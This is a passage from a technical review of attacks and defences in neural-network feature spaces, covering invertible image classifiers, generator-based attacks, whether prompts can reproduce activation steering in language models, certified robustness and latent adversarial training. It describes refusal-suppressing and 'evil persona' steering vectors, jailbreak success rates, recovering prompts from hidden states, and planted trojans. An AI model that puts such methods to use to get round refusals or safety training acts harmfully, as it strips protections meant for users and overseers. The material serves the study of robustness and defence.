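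Suppose a block takes two pixel values between 0 and 1, u = 0.2 and v = 0.5, and outputs (v, u + F(v)), where F(v) = ReLU(2v − 0.6). Then F(0.5) = 0.4, so the block outputs (0.5, 0.6). Subtracting F(0.5) from 0.6 recovers u = 0.2.

Now suppose an attacker changes the output to (0.5, 1.5). The only input that produces this output has v = 0.5 and u = 1.5 − 0.4 = 1.1, but 1.1 is not a legal pixel value. If the attacker clips u to 1, the block computes (0.5, 1.4), which leaves a gap of 0.1. So every feature vector has a preimage among the real-valued inputs, but for many of them that preimage is not a valid image.

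Only one of the two versions of i-RevNet has this property. It keeps 150,528 numbers at every layer, the same as a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, and its error rate on ImageNet is 26.7%, compared with 24.7% for a standard ResNet. The other version matches the ResNet's error rate but first pads the input with zeros to make its layers wider. An attacker who edits its features and runs it backwards will usually find non-zero numbers where the padding should be, which means the edited features have no preimage. In both versions, the inverse doesn't cover the final averaging and classification steps, which discard information.

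Running the network backwards can also magnify small changes. Jacobsen and colleagues report that i-RevNet's inverse is very sensitive in many directions, so a modest edit to the features can require an enormous change to the pixels. They found no significant rounding errors in their network. But *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks* (Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues, 2020) shows that common invertible designs can become impossible to invert accurately on a computer, even though an exact inverse exists mathematically.

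An exact inverse makes some attacks simple. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, trained an invertible classifier whose final layer contains the 1,000 class scores and, separately, all the remaining information about the image. They combined the class scores from one photograph with everything else from another, then ran the network backwards once, without using gradients or a search. The resulting image looked like the second photograph but had exactly the class scores of the first. For an ordinary ResNet-152, which has no inverse, they had to search over pixels, and the scores matched only approximately.

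An attacker who can accept an approximate match doesn't need to invert the network. Chaturvedi and Garain ran their pixel search on the fully invertible i-RevNet, starting from an image of one class and imitating 100 images from other classes. They succeeded for 86 with pixel changes of at most 2 on a 0–255 scale, and for all 100 with changes of at most 10. Invertibility guarantees that different images have different features, but the features may still be close enough to get the same label.

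### Attacks through an image generator

Some attacks called "latent-space" attacks change the internal values of a separate network that generates images. The generator G turns a short list of numbers z, the latent code, into an image, and the target model classifies that image:

$$M(G(z)) = g(f(G(z)))$$

The attacker adjusts the code z, which the generator turns into an image. The target computes its own features from that image, so the consistency gap in the target is zero whatever z is. The generator's last step usually keeps pixel values in the legal range, so the attacker only has to round them and check the saved file.

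The code z may itself be unusual. If the generator comes with an encoder, encoding G(z) may not return z. This mismatch is in the generator's own feature space and doesn't affect what the target computes. The same is true of the style attack when its target is a ResNet-50, because the VGG encoder and the decoder together act as an image generator and the mismatch is in their feature space.

An attacker who wants to alter a particular photograph must first find a code that reproduces it. Any reconstruction error becomes a visible change to the photograph. Diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise over many steps, have the same problem when the attacker starts from an existing picture.

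Poor reconstruction can make an attack look much better than it is. Shukla and Banerjee (2023), in *Generating Adversarial Attacks in the Latent Space*, tested a simple baseline that compresses a CIFAR-10 image to 32 numbers, moves them towards another class and decodes the result. It changed the label of 91.6% of images, but the decoded images barely resembled the originals, scoring about 0.01 for similarity on a scale where identical images score 1. Shukla and Banerjee call the high success rate spurious.

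Their main method produces far more recognisable images, but it trains the generator and the classifier together, and one of the classifier's training goals is to give generated images the wrong label. The 85.7% success rate for chosen labels on CIFAR-10 is therefore weak evidence of how well the method would work on a classifier that somebody else has trained. The joint training also seems to harm the classifier, which labels only 71.7% of the original images correctly, compared with 93.7% for the baseline classifier.

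## Language models: can a prompt reproduce a steered activation?

A pixel search can approach its target in tiny steps, because a slightly changed image is still an image. Prompts are made of discrete tokens, so they can't be adjusted this finely. Researchers steer language models by writing directly into their activations, which can take any real value. Almost none of the activations they write can be reproduced exactly by a prompt, but a prompt may still cause the same behaviour.

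### Tokens, embeddings and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Mistral 7B has 32,000 of them and Llama 3.1 has about 128,000. The model replaces each token with its embedding, a learned vector of d numbers. Leaving normalisation aside, each layer then adds two corrections to the vector h_i at every position i:

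$$\tilde h_i = h_i + \mathrm{Attn}(h_1,\dots,h_i), \qquad h_i^{\text{next}} = \tilde h_i + \mathrm{MLP}(\tilde h_i)$$

Attention brings in information from the current and earlier positions, and the MLP, a small network, processes each position separately. The model adds their outputs to each position's vector, and this running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final position's vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and runs again.

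The vector at each position depends only on the token at that position and the tokens before it.

Activation steering adds a fixed vector v, multiplied by a strength λ, to the residual stream, usually at every position. If it acts at a single layer, the steered vector for a given text is

$$\tilde r_i = r_i + \lambda v$$

where r_i is the vector that the unmodified model computes there. Researchers often find v by taking a difference of means. They run the model on two sets of prompts that differ in some respect, such as harmful and harmless requests, average the activations at the last token of each set, and subtract one average from the other. Removing a refusal vector found in this way can make a model answer requests that it would normally refuse.

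### Prompts reach only isolated points

The front part f now maps a prompt to its activations at the steered layer, and the reachable set contains the activations of every possible prompt. Mistral's vocabulary allows about 10⁴⁵ prompts of ten tokens, but a real model's vocabulary and input length are both limited, so the reachable set is finite and there is some empty space around each of its points. Without a length limit, the set would be countably infinite. It would still have zero volume, but its points could lie arbitrarily close together, as fractions do on the number line.

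*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) treats both text and image inputs as countable. Text differs from images in how its inputs are spaced, because the nearest alternative to a token is a different token with its own embedding.

### Different prompts give different activations

Two prompts could in principle produce the same vector, since many parts of a transformer, such as its normalisation layers, discard information. But Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that this almost never happens. If the initial weights are random and training takes any finite number of gradient steps, then with probability one no two prompts within the length limit produce the same vector at their last position.

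The proof compares two prompts, s and s′, through the function

$$h(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta) \rVert^2$$

where θ stands for all the model's weights and r for the vector at the last position. The prompts collide exactly when h is zero.

1. The function h is real-analytic, meaning that near every point it equals its own Taylor series. This follows because the model combines sums, products, exponentials and other analytic functions.
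2. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set without volume. For example, x² − 1 is zero only at 1 and −1. ReLU is zero for every negative number but positive elsewhere, so it is not analytic, and the proof requires a smooth function such as GELU instead.
3. One setting of the weights with h > 0 is therefore enough to rule out the first possibility. If the prompts end differently, switch off all the layers and give the two endings different embeddings. If they differ only earlier, set an attention head to copy information from the first mismatch to the last position.
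4. Random initial weights have zero probability of falling in a set without volume. A gradient step can't move a positive share of possible starting weights into such a set, so training preserves the result.

Deliberately chosen weights can still cause a collision, most simply by giving two tokens the same embedding. The theorem also assumes that weights and activations are exact real numbers, which computers only approximate.

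To test the result on trained models, Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-position vectors of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions, meaning no two vectors within 0.000001 of each other. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest two vectors were 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.620 apart after the last. They then took the ten prompts with the closest vectors, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared all the results. This gave over 343 billion pairs each for GPT-2 Small and Gemma 3 1B, again with no collisions.

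### Recovering a prompt from its activations

Injectivity means that the activations identify the prompt. SipIt, an algorithm by the same researchers, recovers that prompt from the model's weights and the vectors at every position of one layer.

1. Start at the first position with an empty prompt.
2. Choose a token that has not yet been tried, append it to the prompt recovered so far, and run the model up to the chosen layer.
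3. Compare the resulting vector with the observed one. If they match within a small tolerance, keep the token and move on to the next position. Otherwise, try another token.

Suppose the vocabulary contains only a, b and c, and the hidden prompt is "a b". SipIt compares the first observed vector with those for a, b and c, and only a matches. It then compares the second observed vector with those for "a a", "a b" and "a c", and only "a b" matches. Recovering a prompt of T tokens takes at most T times the vocabulary size in trials, whereas the number of trials needed to search over complete prompts would grow exponentially with T.

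The order of the trials affects only the speed. SipIt optimises a free vector in place of the unknown embedding and tries the tokens closest to it first. On GPT-2 Small, this ordering reduced the average time for a 20-token prompt from about 3,890 seconds to 28, and SipIt recovered all 100 prompts without error. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) ran the published code on 100 other prompts, each ten tokens long, and also recovered every one.

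SipIt tolerates some noise. Let Δ be the smallest distance between the vectors that any two candidate tokens would produce at a position. If the observed vector is less than Δ/2 from the correct token's vector, the correct token is still the closest. So a steering vector shorter than Δ/2 would not stop SipIt from recovering the original prompt, as long as its matching tolerance is set large enough.

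### Three kinds of steering vector

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, by Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, extends the injectivity proof to steering. Its three theorems concern progressively less random vectors.

A random steering vector λv drawn from a continuous distribution has zero probability of turning r_i into the natural vector r′_k of another prompt. To do so, λv must equal r′_k − r_i exactly. Each pair of prompts and positions allows only one such vector, so only finitely many vectors would work.

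**Difference-of-means vectors.** This argument fails for vectors that researchers compute from the model, because v then depends on the same weights as the activations. An exact match is even guaranteed if the first set contains only the prompt p′ and the second only the prompt p. In that case v is the difference between their activations, so adding it to p's last activation gives exactly that of p′. The theorem therefore requires at least two prompts in each set. It also assumes that the prompts vary in length and that no position has the same token in every prompt, which ordinary contrast sets satisfy.

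An attacker who wants r̃_i = r′_k can compute the required difference and use it as the steering vector. The third theorem shows that, with probability one, the same vector fails at the next position, because a match there would require the two natural activations to differ by exactly the same amount again.

All three proofs use the squared distance between the steered and natural activations as a function of the weights:

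$$g(\theta) = \lVert r'_k(\theta) - \tilde r_i(\theta) \rVert^2$$

When v is random, it is an additional variable. When v is a difference of means, it is a finite combination of activations, so both v and g are analytic in the weights. We still need to find one setting of the weights for which g is positive.

When i and k are different positions, Mishra and colleagues switch off the layers and set every token embedding to zero. The activation at each position is then just a position vector, P_i or P_k, and they choose these two to point in different directions. (All other position vectors are zero.) Let ζ_k be the share of prompts in the first set that have length k, minus the corresponding share in the second set, and define ζ_i in the same way. With λ = 1, the steering vector is ζ_kP_k + ζ_iP_i, and

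$$g = \lVert (1-\zeta_k)P_k - (1+\zeta_i)P_i \rVert^2$$

This is zero only if ζ_k = 1 and ζ_i = −1, which means every prompt in the first set has length k and every prompt in the second has length i. The assumption about lengths excludes this case, so g is positive for these artificial weights. It follows that g is zero only on a set of measure zero, and the weights of a normally trained model have zero probability of falling in that set.

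The third theorem depends on adding the same vector at every position. An attacker who can choose a separate vector for each position can reproduce the activations of any prompt of the same length by setting v_i = r′_i − r_i, where r_i is the original prompt's activation at position i and r′_i is the other prompt's. A prompt can produce these steered activations by construction, so the steering is useful only to an attacker who wants to imitate a prompt.

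### What happened in three small models

Mishra and colleagues tested steering on Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen 2.5 0.5B and Gemma 3 1B. They used one vector that suppresses refusal and one that gives the model an "evil" persona, with ten prompts for each. SipIt recovered the original prompts from the natural activations in all three models. It failed at the first token of every prompt when given the steered activations, because no token in the vocabulary produced a matching activation.

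This failure is stronger evidence than an unsuccessful search usually is. The first vector depends only on the first token, and SipIt tried every token, so no prompt has a first vector that matches the first steered vector. The search did not rule out a match at a later position in a longer prompt.

When Mishra and colleagues instead accepted the nearest token at each position, they usually got the original prompt back, sometimes with a few small differences. The model then gave its unsteered answer. The fitting step in the earlier two-feature example also returned the original input, even though a different input could produce the wrong class. A failed fit therefore doesn't prove that an attack is impossible.

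Mishra and colleagues searched among longer prompts by putting up to 64 examples of harmful requests and compliant answers before the test request. If the examples worked in the same way as steering, they should have moved the activations at the test request and its answer towards the steered ones. In the Llama model, the activations moved further from the steered ones as the number of examples grew, even though the model refused less often with 32 or 64 examples. In the other models, the distance stayed nearly constant or rose slightly.

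The comparison has two weaknesses. Mishra and colleagues report no control with harmless examples of the same length, so part of the increase may come from a longer context. They also counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no phrase from a list of common refusals. One answer counted as successful turned a request for a hacking program into a harmless program for promoting a secure network. Fewer refusals therefore do not necessarily mean that the model behaved as it did under steering.

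In a third test, Mishra and colleagues controlled the text more tightly by giving the Llama model a steered answer to copy. The model copied it word for word, but its activations at those words still didn't match the steered ones.

They also compared steering with a simple text-only attack on 572 harmful requests. In six ordinary models, the text attack succeeded on 77% to nearly 100% of the requests and steering on 98% to 100%. The seventh model was a version of Llama 3 8B that had undergone latent adversarial training, which trains a model to behave well under worst-case changes to its activations. On this model, the text attack succeeded on 0% of the requests and steering on 91%. Steering can therefore succeed where a given text attack fails, though other text attacks might still work.

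### What an exact match leaves open

According to the paper's abstract, almost surely "no prompt can reproduce the same internal behavior". The theorems support this if "the same" means exactly equal. One caption has the stronger claim that no real prompt exhibits steered model behaviour, which doesn't follow from the theorems if "behaviour" means the text the model writes.

An unreachable activation can be so close to a reachable one that the difference doesn't affect the model's behaviour. Suppose a researcher scales the steering vector down to a billionth of its usual size. The theorems still apply, so almost surely no prompt produces the steered activations exactly. But the model's most likely next token will nearly always be the same as without steering, so the original prompt alone reproduces the behaviour.

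Mishra and colleagues leave for future work the question of how close a prompt can come to a steered activation. The margin test for decoded images applies here too, with m as the lead of the model's preferred token over the next best and L as the limit on how fast that lead can change as the activation moves. Any prompt whose activation is within m/L of the steered one produces the same token. To guarantee the same continuation, the prompt has to pass this test again for each new token. Nobody in this line of work has measured m and L for steered models, so the observed distances don't show whether a prompt comes close enough.

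Distance from the steered activation is also an imperfect guide to behaviour. In the token-by-token search, the original prompt was usually the nearest match, yet it produced the opposite behaviour. A prompt whose activation is far away can still cross the same decision boundary at another point, as the prompts with many examples did when they reduced refusals. To rule out such prompts, we would have to account for the output of every reachable activation, and the theorems are only about how activations compare with one another.

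A separate difficulty is that computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so describing a set as having no volume has no useful meaning. In a model with 2,048 16-bit numbers per position, one position can hold at most about 10⁹⁸⁶⁴ different vectors. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, prompts of more than about 1,930 tokens outnumber these vectors, so some of them must share a vector at the last position. For prompts this long, counting also cannot prove that a particular steered vector is unreachable.

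Matching several positions at once is much stricter. Even if the model accepts prompts of 128,000 tokens, there are more possible sequences of 67 vectors than prompts, so most such sequences have no prompt that produces them.

Experiments with reduced precision agree with the theory so far. Nikolaou and colleagues stored the weights of three models in 4 or 8 bits and found no collisions, and the smallest distance between prompts grew in every case. Their claim that it more than doubled holds for all three models at 8 bits but only one at 4 bits. Mishra and colleagues repeated their tests on a 4-bit Llama and got similar results. These experiments don't rule out rare matches among very long prompts, which no experiment can search exhaustively.

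### Why free embeddings change the answer

The surjectivity theorem of Jiang and Haghtalab assumes that the input vectors can be chosen freely, so it doesn't contradict the theorems on steering. Freely chosen input vectors can produce a steered activation even when no prompt does.

| What the attacker controls | Possible inputs | Can the steered activations occur exactly? |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Finitely many token sequences | Almost surely not |
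| All the embeddings | Any real vectors | Yes, in GPT-style transformers |
| The residual stream | No input needed | Yes, the attacker writes them in |

A toy model with one number per embedding shows how a free embedding can reproduce a steered activation that no token can. Suppose the vocabulary contains two tokens, with embeddings 0 and 1, and the activation is f(x) = x + 0.1 sin x. Text can then produce only two activations, 0 and about 1.08. Adding 0.5 to the first by steering gives 0.5, which neither token produces. A free embedding of about 0.456 does produce it, but rounding that embedding to the nearest token gives 0, the original input.

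Mishra and colleagues optimised between 1 and 15 free vectors in front of an ordinary prompt and failed to reproduce the steered answers. Controlling only some of the embeddings may not be enough, or the optimiser may have missed a solution. The result doesn't contradict Jiang and Haghtalab, whose theorem lets the attacker replace the prompt's vectors too. When Mishra and colleagues replaced the free vectors with the nearest real tokens, the model went back to refusing.

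Słowikowski and Majewski found the same gap while recovering prompts. Their method optimises a free embedding until the model's vector is close to the observed one, then chooses a token. Sometimes the free embedding gave nearly the right vector but led to the wrong token. Most of these errors involved common function words, whose embeddings lie in crowded regions. Testing up to 10,000 nearby tokens instead of 2,000 and searching for longer raised the share of perfectly recovered prompts from 66.9% to 97.5%.

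### How closely steering can imitate a prompt

Researchers have also asked the reverse question, whether steering can reproduce the effect of a prompt. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, start with a single attention head, the unit that collects information from earlier positions. It gives each position j a weight a_j, which depends on the position doing the reading, and outputs the weighted average of the positions' values:

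$$o = \frac{\sum_j a_j v_j}{\sum_j a_j}$$

Suppose the last token of a request has weight 3 and value 2, and the rest of the text has weight 4 and value 1. A researcher appends a one-token instruction with weight 1 and value 6. The output is (3·2 + 4·1 + 1·6)/8 = 2. Steering can produce the same output without the extra token by giving the last token of the request weight 4 and value 3, since (4·3 + 4·1)/8 = 2.

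In general, the steered token must take on the combined weight of the two tokens and their weighted average value. If h_t and h_p are the vectors of the request's last token and the added token, with weights a_t and a_p, the required steering vector is

$$r = \frac{a_p}{a_t+a_p}\,(h_p-h_t) + c\,z$$

The first term moves the value to the average, which in the example is a quarter of the way from 2 to 6. The second term uses a direction z that changes the token's weight but not its value, and c sets the size of the change. The theorem requires such a direction to exist.

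The match is exact for one reading position, but another position may give the tokens different weights. If it gives the added token weight 3 instead of 1, the average value becomes (3·2 + 3·6)/6 = 4, while the steered token still has value 3. Zhu and Zhu show that the match holds for a limited family of reading positions, and that outside this family the error grows at most in proportion to the distance from it. Longer instructions and more steered tokens add further conditions. In OLMo 3 7B, measured errors rose with distance from the family and tended to rise with the number of tokens, as predicted.

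The proof holds the other activations fixed and leaves out normalisation and position information. A layer has many heads, and a single vector that works for all of them may not exist. Changes at one layer also change the inputs to later layers. Zhu and Zhu state that they have not established equivalence for a whole model. Even that result would show that steering can imitate prompts, which does not imply that prompts can imitate steering.

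The steering vectors people use in practice are not built to imitate a prompt. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) found that popular steering methods don't reproduce how prompts act inside a model. Adjusting the strength separately for each token brought steering closer to prompting and improved the results. Prompts still worked better for complex instructions, whose effects a single direction could not represent. Zhu and Zhu compared their constructed vectors with difference-of-means vectors for safety in OLMo and found positive similarity at the layers they tested. They call the two "highly correlated" in the main text but describe only a partial alignment in the appendix.

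For their behavioural tests, they used what they call Prefix Steering, which applies ordinary difference-of-means vectors only to the last token of the prompt, or to that token and the next four positions. Across four models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and five tasks, Prefix Steering often kept much of the effect of steering at every position in the answer, and it did less damage to the models' general abilities. Prompts did well on sentiment, politeness and one answer format, but steering had more effect than prompts on safety and on an answer format that the models tended to avoid.

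Steering could affect a model's output long after it stopped. Steering one token made OLMo begin an answer with "Sorry", and the model then completed the refusal without further steering. In other tests, brief steering at the start changed how a model formatted its final answer, even though a long stretch of reasoning came in between.

Zhu and Zhu offer two possible explanations. The altered activations may continue to influence later positions, or the words the model has already written may sustain the effect. Giving the same words to an unsteered model would help distinguish between these explanations. If that model continued in the same way, the text alone would be enough to sustain the behaviour, even though no prompt reproduces the steered activation that started it.

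## Certification and training that use unreachable values on purpose

An attack that relies on an unreachable internal value may fail because no allowed input produces that value. A defender can still use unreachable values. If a network gives the right answer for a set of internal values that includes every reachable one, it gives the right answer for every allowed input. The unreachable values in the set only make the test harder to pass. Certification methods use this fact to prove that no small change to an image can alter its label. Latent adversarial training uses a similar idea but doesn't provide a proof.

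### Proving robustness with a set that is too large

A verifier certifies an image by showing that the network keeps the right label under every allowed change. There are too many changed images to test individually, and exact methods are too slow for all but fairly small networks. The verifier therefore checks a relaxation, a larger set with a simpler shape that contains the whole reachable set.

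If the network labels every point in the relaxation correctly, the image is certainly safe. If it mislabels some point, the image may still be safe, because that point may be a spurious counterexample, meaning one that no input produces.

The earlier example shows both outcomes. Its features are ReLU(x) and ReLU(1 − x), and the network predicts class B only when their sum exceeds 1.5. The simplest relaxation gives each feature its own interval. If x runs from 0 to 1, each interval is [0, 1]. The sum can then reach 2 at the point (1, 1), so the verifier can't certify class A, even though no input produces that point.

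A better relaxation preserves the relationship between the features, which here are x and 1 − x. Their sum is exactly 1, so the verifier certifies class A. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) describes the general version of this step, called back-substitution, which replaces each layer's values with linear expressions in the previous layer's values until only the input is left. Interval methods skip this step, so they do not capture which features depend on the same inputs.

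### The outer polytope

If x can go from −0.2 to 1.2, each ReLU sometimes changes its input, and the features are no longer linear in x. Wong and Kolter (2018), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, enclose each such ReLU in a triangle. If the value v before the ReLU lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the output z must satisfy

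$$z \ge 0, \qquad z \ge v, \qquad z \le \frac{u\,(v-l)}{u-l}$$

In the example, l = −0.2 and u = 1.2 for both features. The largest sum that the triangles allow is

$$\frac{1.2\,(x+0.2)}{1.4} + \frac{1.2\,(1.2-x)}{1.4} = 1.2$$

for every x, so the verifier still certifies class A. Separate intervals would allow a sum of 2.4. The triangles do admit some unreachable points, such as (0.6, 0.6) at x = 0.5, where the network really computes (0.5, 0.5). These points do no harm here because they are also in class A.

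If x can range from −0.6 to 1.6, the same calculation gives a largest sum of 1.6, and certification fails. One of the points that cause the failure, (0.8, 0.8), is unreachable, but x = 1.6 does give class B, so certification should fail. A spurious counterexample therefore doesn't mean the network is safe.

For a whole network, the procedure has four steps:

1. Find limits l and u for every neuron's value before its ReLU, over all allowed changes to the image.
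2. Treat the ReLU exactly if l and u have the same sign, and use the triangle otherwise.
3. For each wrong class, find the point in the relaxed set where the right class's score has the smallest lead over the wrong one's.
4. Certify the image if this lead is positive for every wrong class.

The adversarial polytope in the paper's title is the set of final scores that allowed changes can produce, and the relaxed set of scores is its convex outer bound. Step 3 is a linear program with a variable for every activation, and solving it for each image would take too long. Wong and Kolter instead compute a lower limit on the smallest lead with a single backward pass through a slightly modified network. This limit may be lower than the true smallest lead, but if it is positive, the true lead is too.

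This shortcut allows even more unreachable values. According to Jovanović and colleagues, it is equivalent to replacing the triangle with a parallelogram. For a neuron whose value before the ReLU lies between −1 and 3, the parallelogram allows impossible outputs as low as −0.75.

Errors also build up with depth, because the limits at one layer depend on the relaxation of the layers before it. Wong and Kolter warn that loose limits let the adversary choose later activations that no actual input produces.

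| Dataset | Training | Error on unaltered data | Error under PGD | Certified upper limit on error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ordinary | 1.07% | 81.68% | 100% |
| MNIST | with the relaxation | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | ordinary | 9.36% | 81.85% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | with the relaxation | 21.73% | 31.63% | 34.53% |
| Human activity sensors | ordinary | 4.95% | 63.82% | 81.56% |
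| Human activity sensors | with the relaxation | 7.80% | 21.52% | 21.90% |

The true worst-case error lies between the last two columns. On the ordinary MNIST network, 18% of images survived PGD, yet the relaxation certified none of them. The other MNIST network was trained to minimise an upper bound on its worst-case loss over the relaxed set, which also tightens the relaxation. Its two columns differ by only 1.7 percentage points, so at most 1.7% of the images can be false alarms.

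The same test can run on new, unlabeled images, flagging every image whose predicted label it can't certify. Some flagged images will be harmless, but the test never misses an image that an attacker has pushed across a class boundary with an allowed change.

Training the MNIST network took about five hours on one graphics card and between 100 and 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training. *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018) uses random projections to reduce the computation, so that it grows in proportion to the number of hidden neurons instead of its square. Together with other changes, this lowered the certified limit on MNIST from 5.8% to 3.1%.

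### Why a looser set can be better for training

Jovanović and colleagues found that tighter relaxations, which contain fewer unreachable values and are better for checking a network, were worse for training one. They trained the same MNIST network with each of five relaxations, allowing pixel changes of up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their tightness score measures how well each relaxation certifies a network that has had only ordinary training. CAP is Wong and Kolter's method.

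| Relaxation used in training | Tightness | Images certified after training |
|---|---|---|
| Separate intervals (IBP) | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| CAP | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

The problem comes from the optimisation. Jovanović and colleagues prove that if one relaxation is strictly tighter than another, the best possible weights for the tighter one certify at least as many images. Gradient descent doesn't find those weights, and they suggest this is because some relaxations make the loss very sensitive to small changes in the weights and some make it discontinuous.

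CROWN's bounds can jump when a weight changes slightly. For a neuron whose value before the ReLU lies between −1 and 1, CROWN uses zero as the lower limit on the output. If the range narrows to −0.99 to 1, it switches to the rule that the output is at least as large as the input, and the lowest permitted output drops to −0.99. The gradient does not reflect this jump. Interval bounds change more smoothly, which seems to make up for the impossible combinations of values they include.

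### Searching for attacks inside the relaxation

Balunovic and Vechev (2020), in *Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses*, combine certification with adversarial training in a method called COLT (convex layerwise adversarial training). An adversary looks for points inside the relaxation that make certification fail, and the network then trains on them. Training proceeds in stages:

1. Train the whole network on adversarial images from an ordinary PGD attack.
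2. Freeze the first layer, and compute a convex region that contains every value it can output for an allowed change to the image.
3. Search this region for the point with the highest loss, and train the remaining layers to label it correctly.
4. Freeze the next layer, compute a new region there, and continue.

This is a direct feature attack restricted to a set that includes every reachable value. Many of the points it finds will be unreachable, but they would still stop a verifier from certifying the image. The search can miss the worst point, so a separate verifier still has to check the finished network.

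COLT also trains the network to keep the regions small. According to *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022), it adds a penalty based on −l·u for every ReLU whose range includes zero. The value −l·u is the area of the parallelogram around that ReLU. A range from −1 to 3 gives an area of 3. Shifting the range to −0.1 to 3.9 keeps the same width but reduces the area to 0.39.

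Without such a penalty, the search may achieve little. *Adversarial Training and Provable Robustness* (2020), which tests a similar layerwise method, reports that strong adversarial points are easy to find when the region is loose, but training on them doesn't guarantee a tighter region. Most of the benefit from layerwise training came from the first two layers.

On CIFAR-10 with pixel changes of up to 2 on a scale from 0 to 255, COLT certified 60.5% of images and classified 78.4% of unaltered images correctly. The best competing method at the time reached 54.0% and 71.5%. *Improving the Certified Robustness of Neural Networks via Consistency Regularization* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), by a different group from the one behind D2B, compared COLT with plain interval training on the same network.

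| Allowed pixel change | Method | Accuracy on unaltered images | Images certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | COLT | 80.0% | 58.6% |
| 2 | Intervals | 58.0% | 47.8% |
| 8 | COLT | 51.3% | 26.7% |
| 8 | Intervals | 47.8% | 24.9% |

COLT's large advantage nearly disappears when the allowed change is 8. Relaxations get looser as the allowed change grows, so this may be another effect of loose regions. COLT is also slow to check. Balunovic and Vechev warn in their published code that certifying all 10,000 test images can take several days.

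### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training doesn't calculate which values are reachable. It lets an attacker add any small change δ to the features at one layer, and trains the network to give the right answer anyway:

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i \ \max_{\lVert \delta_i \rVert \le \epsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, L is the loss, and y_i is the right answer for the input x_i. The trainer approximates the inner maximum with a few steps of PGD on δ_i, then updates the weights to lower the loss at the resulting δ_i. Ordinary adversarial training is the same except that δ_i changes the input, so the first term becomes f(x_i + δ_i).

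Changing a layer's values directly can stand in for input attacks that the trainer doesn't know about. Suppose somebody later finds a harmful input x′. If f is the part of the network up to that layer, the later layers receive f(x′) instead of f(x), a change of δ = f(x′) − f(x). If δ is no larger than ε, and the network gives the right answer for every change to f(x) up to that size, the attack fails regardless of what x′ looks like.

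In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) note that the maps between layers are usually not surjective, so no real input can produce some of the internal states used in training. They attribute the method's potential to this, because it lets training cover failures for which developers have no examples. Their threat model doesn't include anyone who can edit activations in the deployed model.

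The argument requires that PGD find the worst change and that the permitted changes include those that real attacks cause, but latent adversarial training guarantees neither. In the two-feature example, with a clean input of 0.5 and ε = 0.5, the permitted region includes the unreachable point (0.8, 0.8). It leaves out (1, 0), which the allowed input x = 1 produces, because that point is 0.71 away from the clean input's features. A certification method would have to include (1, 0).

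The choice of ε therefore matters, but features have no natural scale. Kumari and colleagues reused the cap from their attack, which was based on the average shift from adversarial images. Casper and colleagues tried a range of values and found ε hard to interpret or choose on principle. They also clipped the altered activations to the current batch's range to reduce the risk of training on irrelevant states. Clipping removes extreme values but still allows impossible combinations of values.

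The choice of layer also matters, because an attack on a very late layer leaves few layers that could learn to correct the change. Kumari and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 the benefit grew with depth and then fell near the end of the network. In transformers, Casper and colleagues got their best results from fairly early layers, such as layer 4 of 32.

### Image classifiers

Kumari and colleagues started with adversarially trained networks. These networks resisted changes to the image fairly well but were still vulnerable to small changes in the features of their later layers. A few more rounds of training on adversarial images and adversarial features together improved their resistance to image attacks. In the best setting for CIFAR-10, the features counted for 80% of the loss.

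The table compares this with the same amount of extra training on adversarial images alone. Accuracy under attack uses PGD with 100 steps.

| Dataset | Under attack, images only | Under attack, with features | Unaltered, images only | Unaltered, with features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.19% | 53.04% | 87.27% | 87.80% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.21% | 26.41% | 60.38% | 60.94% |
| SVHN | 53.52% | 59.97% | 91.88% | 91.65% |
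| Restricted ImageNet | 16.04% | 20.11% | 91.83% | 89.86% |
| MNIST | 92.92% | 93.31% | 98.40% | 98.38% |

Adding random noise to the features instead had almost no effect (46.41% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10), and a one-step attack on the features helped much less than PGD did. So the benefit comes from finding harmful feature changes, not just unusual ones. Kumari and colleagues found that the advantage on CIFAR-10 remained under several attacks that don't use the network's gradients, but stronger attacks have appeared since 2019 and might reduce it.

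Casper and colleagues asked whether the method also helps against problems unlike those in training. They planted eight trojans in a ResNet-50. A trojan is a hidden response to a particular trigger, such as a small patch that makes the network output a fixed wrong label. They then trained the network further on clean images, with adversarial changes to either the pixels or the values in a late layer, and tested it on the trojans and on 18 kinds of attack not used in training.

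They judged each method by its trade-offs between accuracy on ordinary images and robustness, measured as the area under the curve of best trade-offs. Feature training improved this area by 68% more than pixel training did for both the new attacks and patch trojans, and by 1.5% more for trojans with natural triggers. Pixel training left most networks more vulnerable to the new attacks than before. A realistic threat model in training can therefore still be too narrow.

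### Language models

Searching for harmful text is slow, so trainers of language models have another reason to work on internal values. In a text classifier, Casper and colleagues found that feature training brought gains of only about 1% against both human-written attacks and trojans. But the method they compared it with also trained on vectors that no text produces, because it changed the token embeddings.

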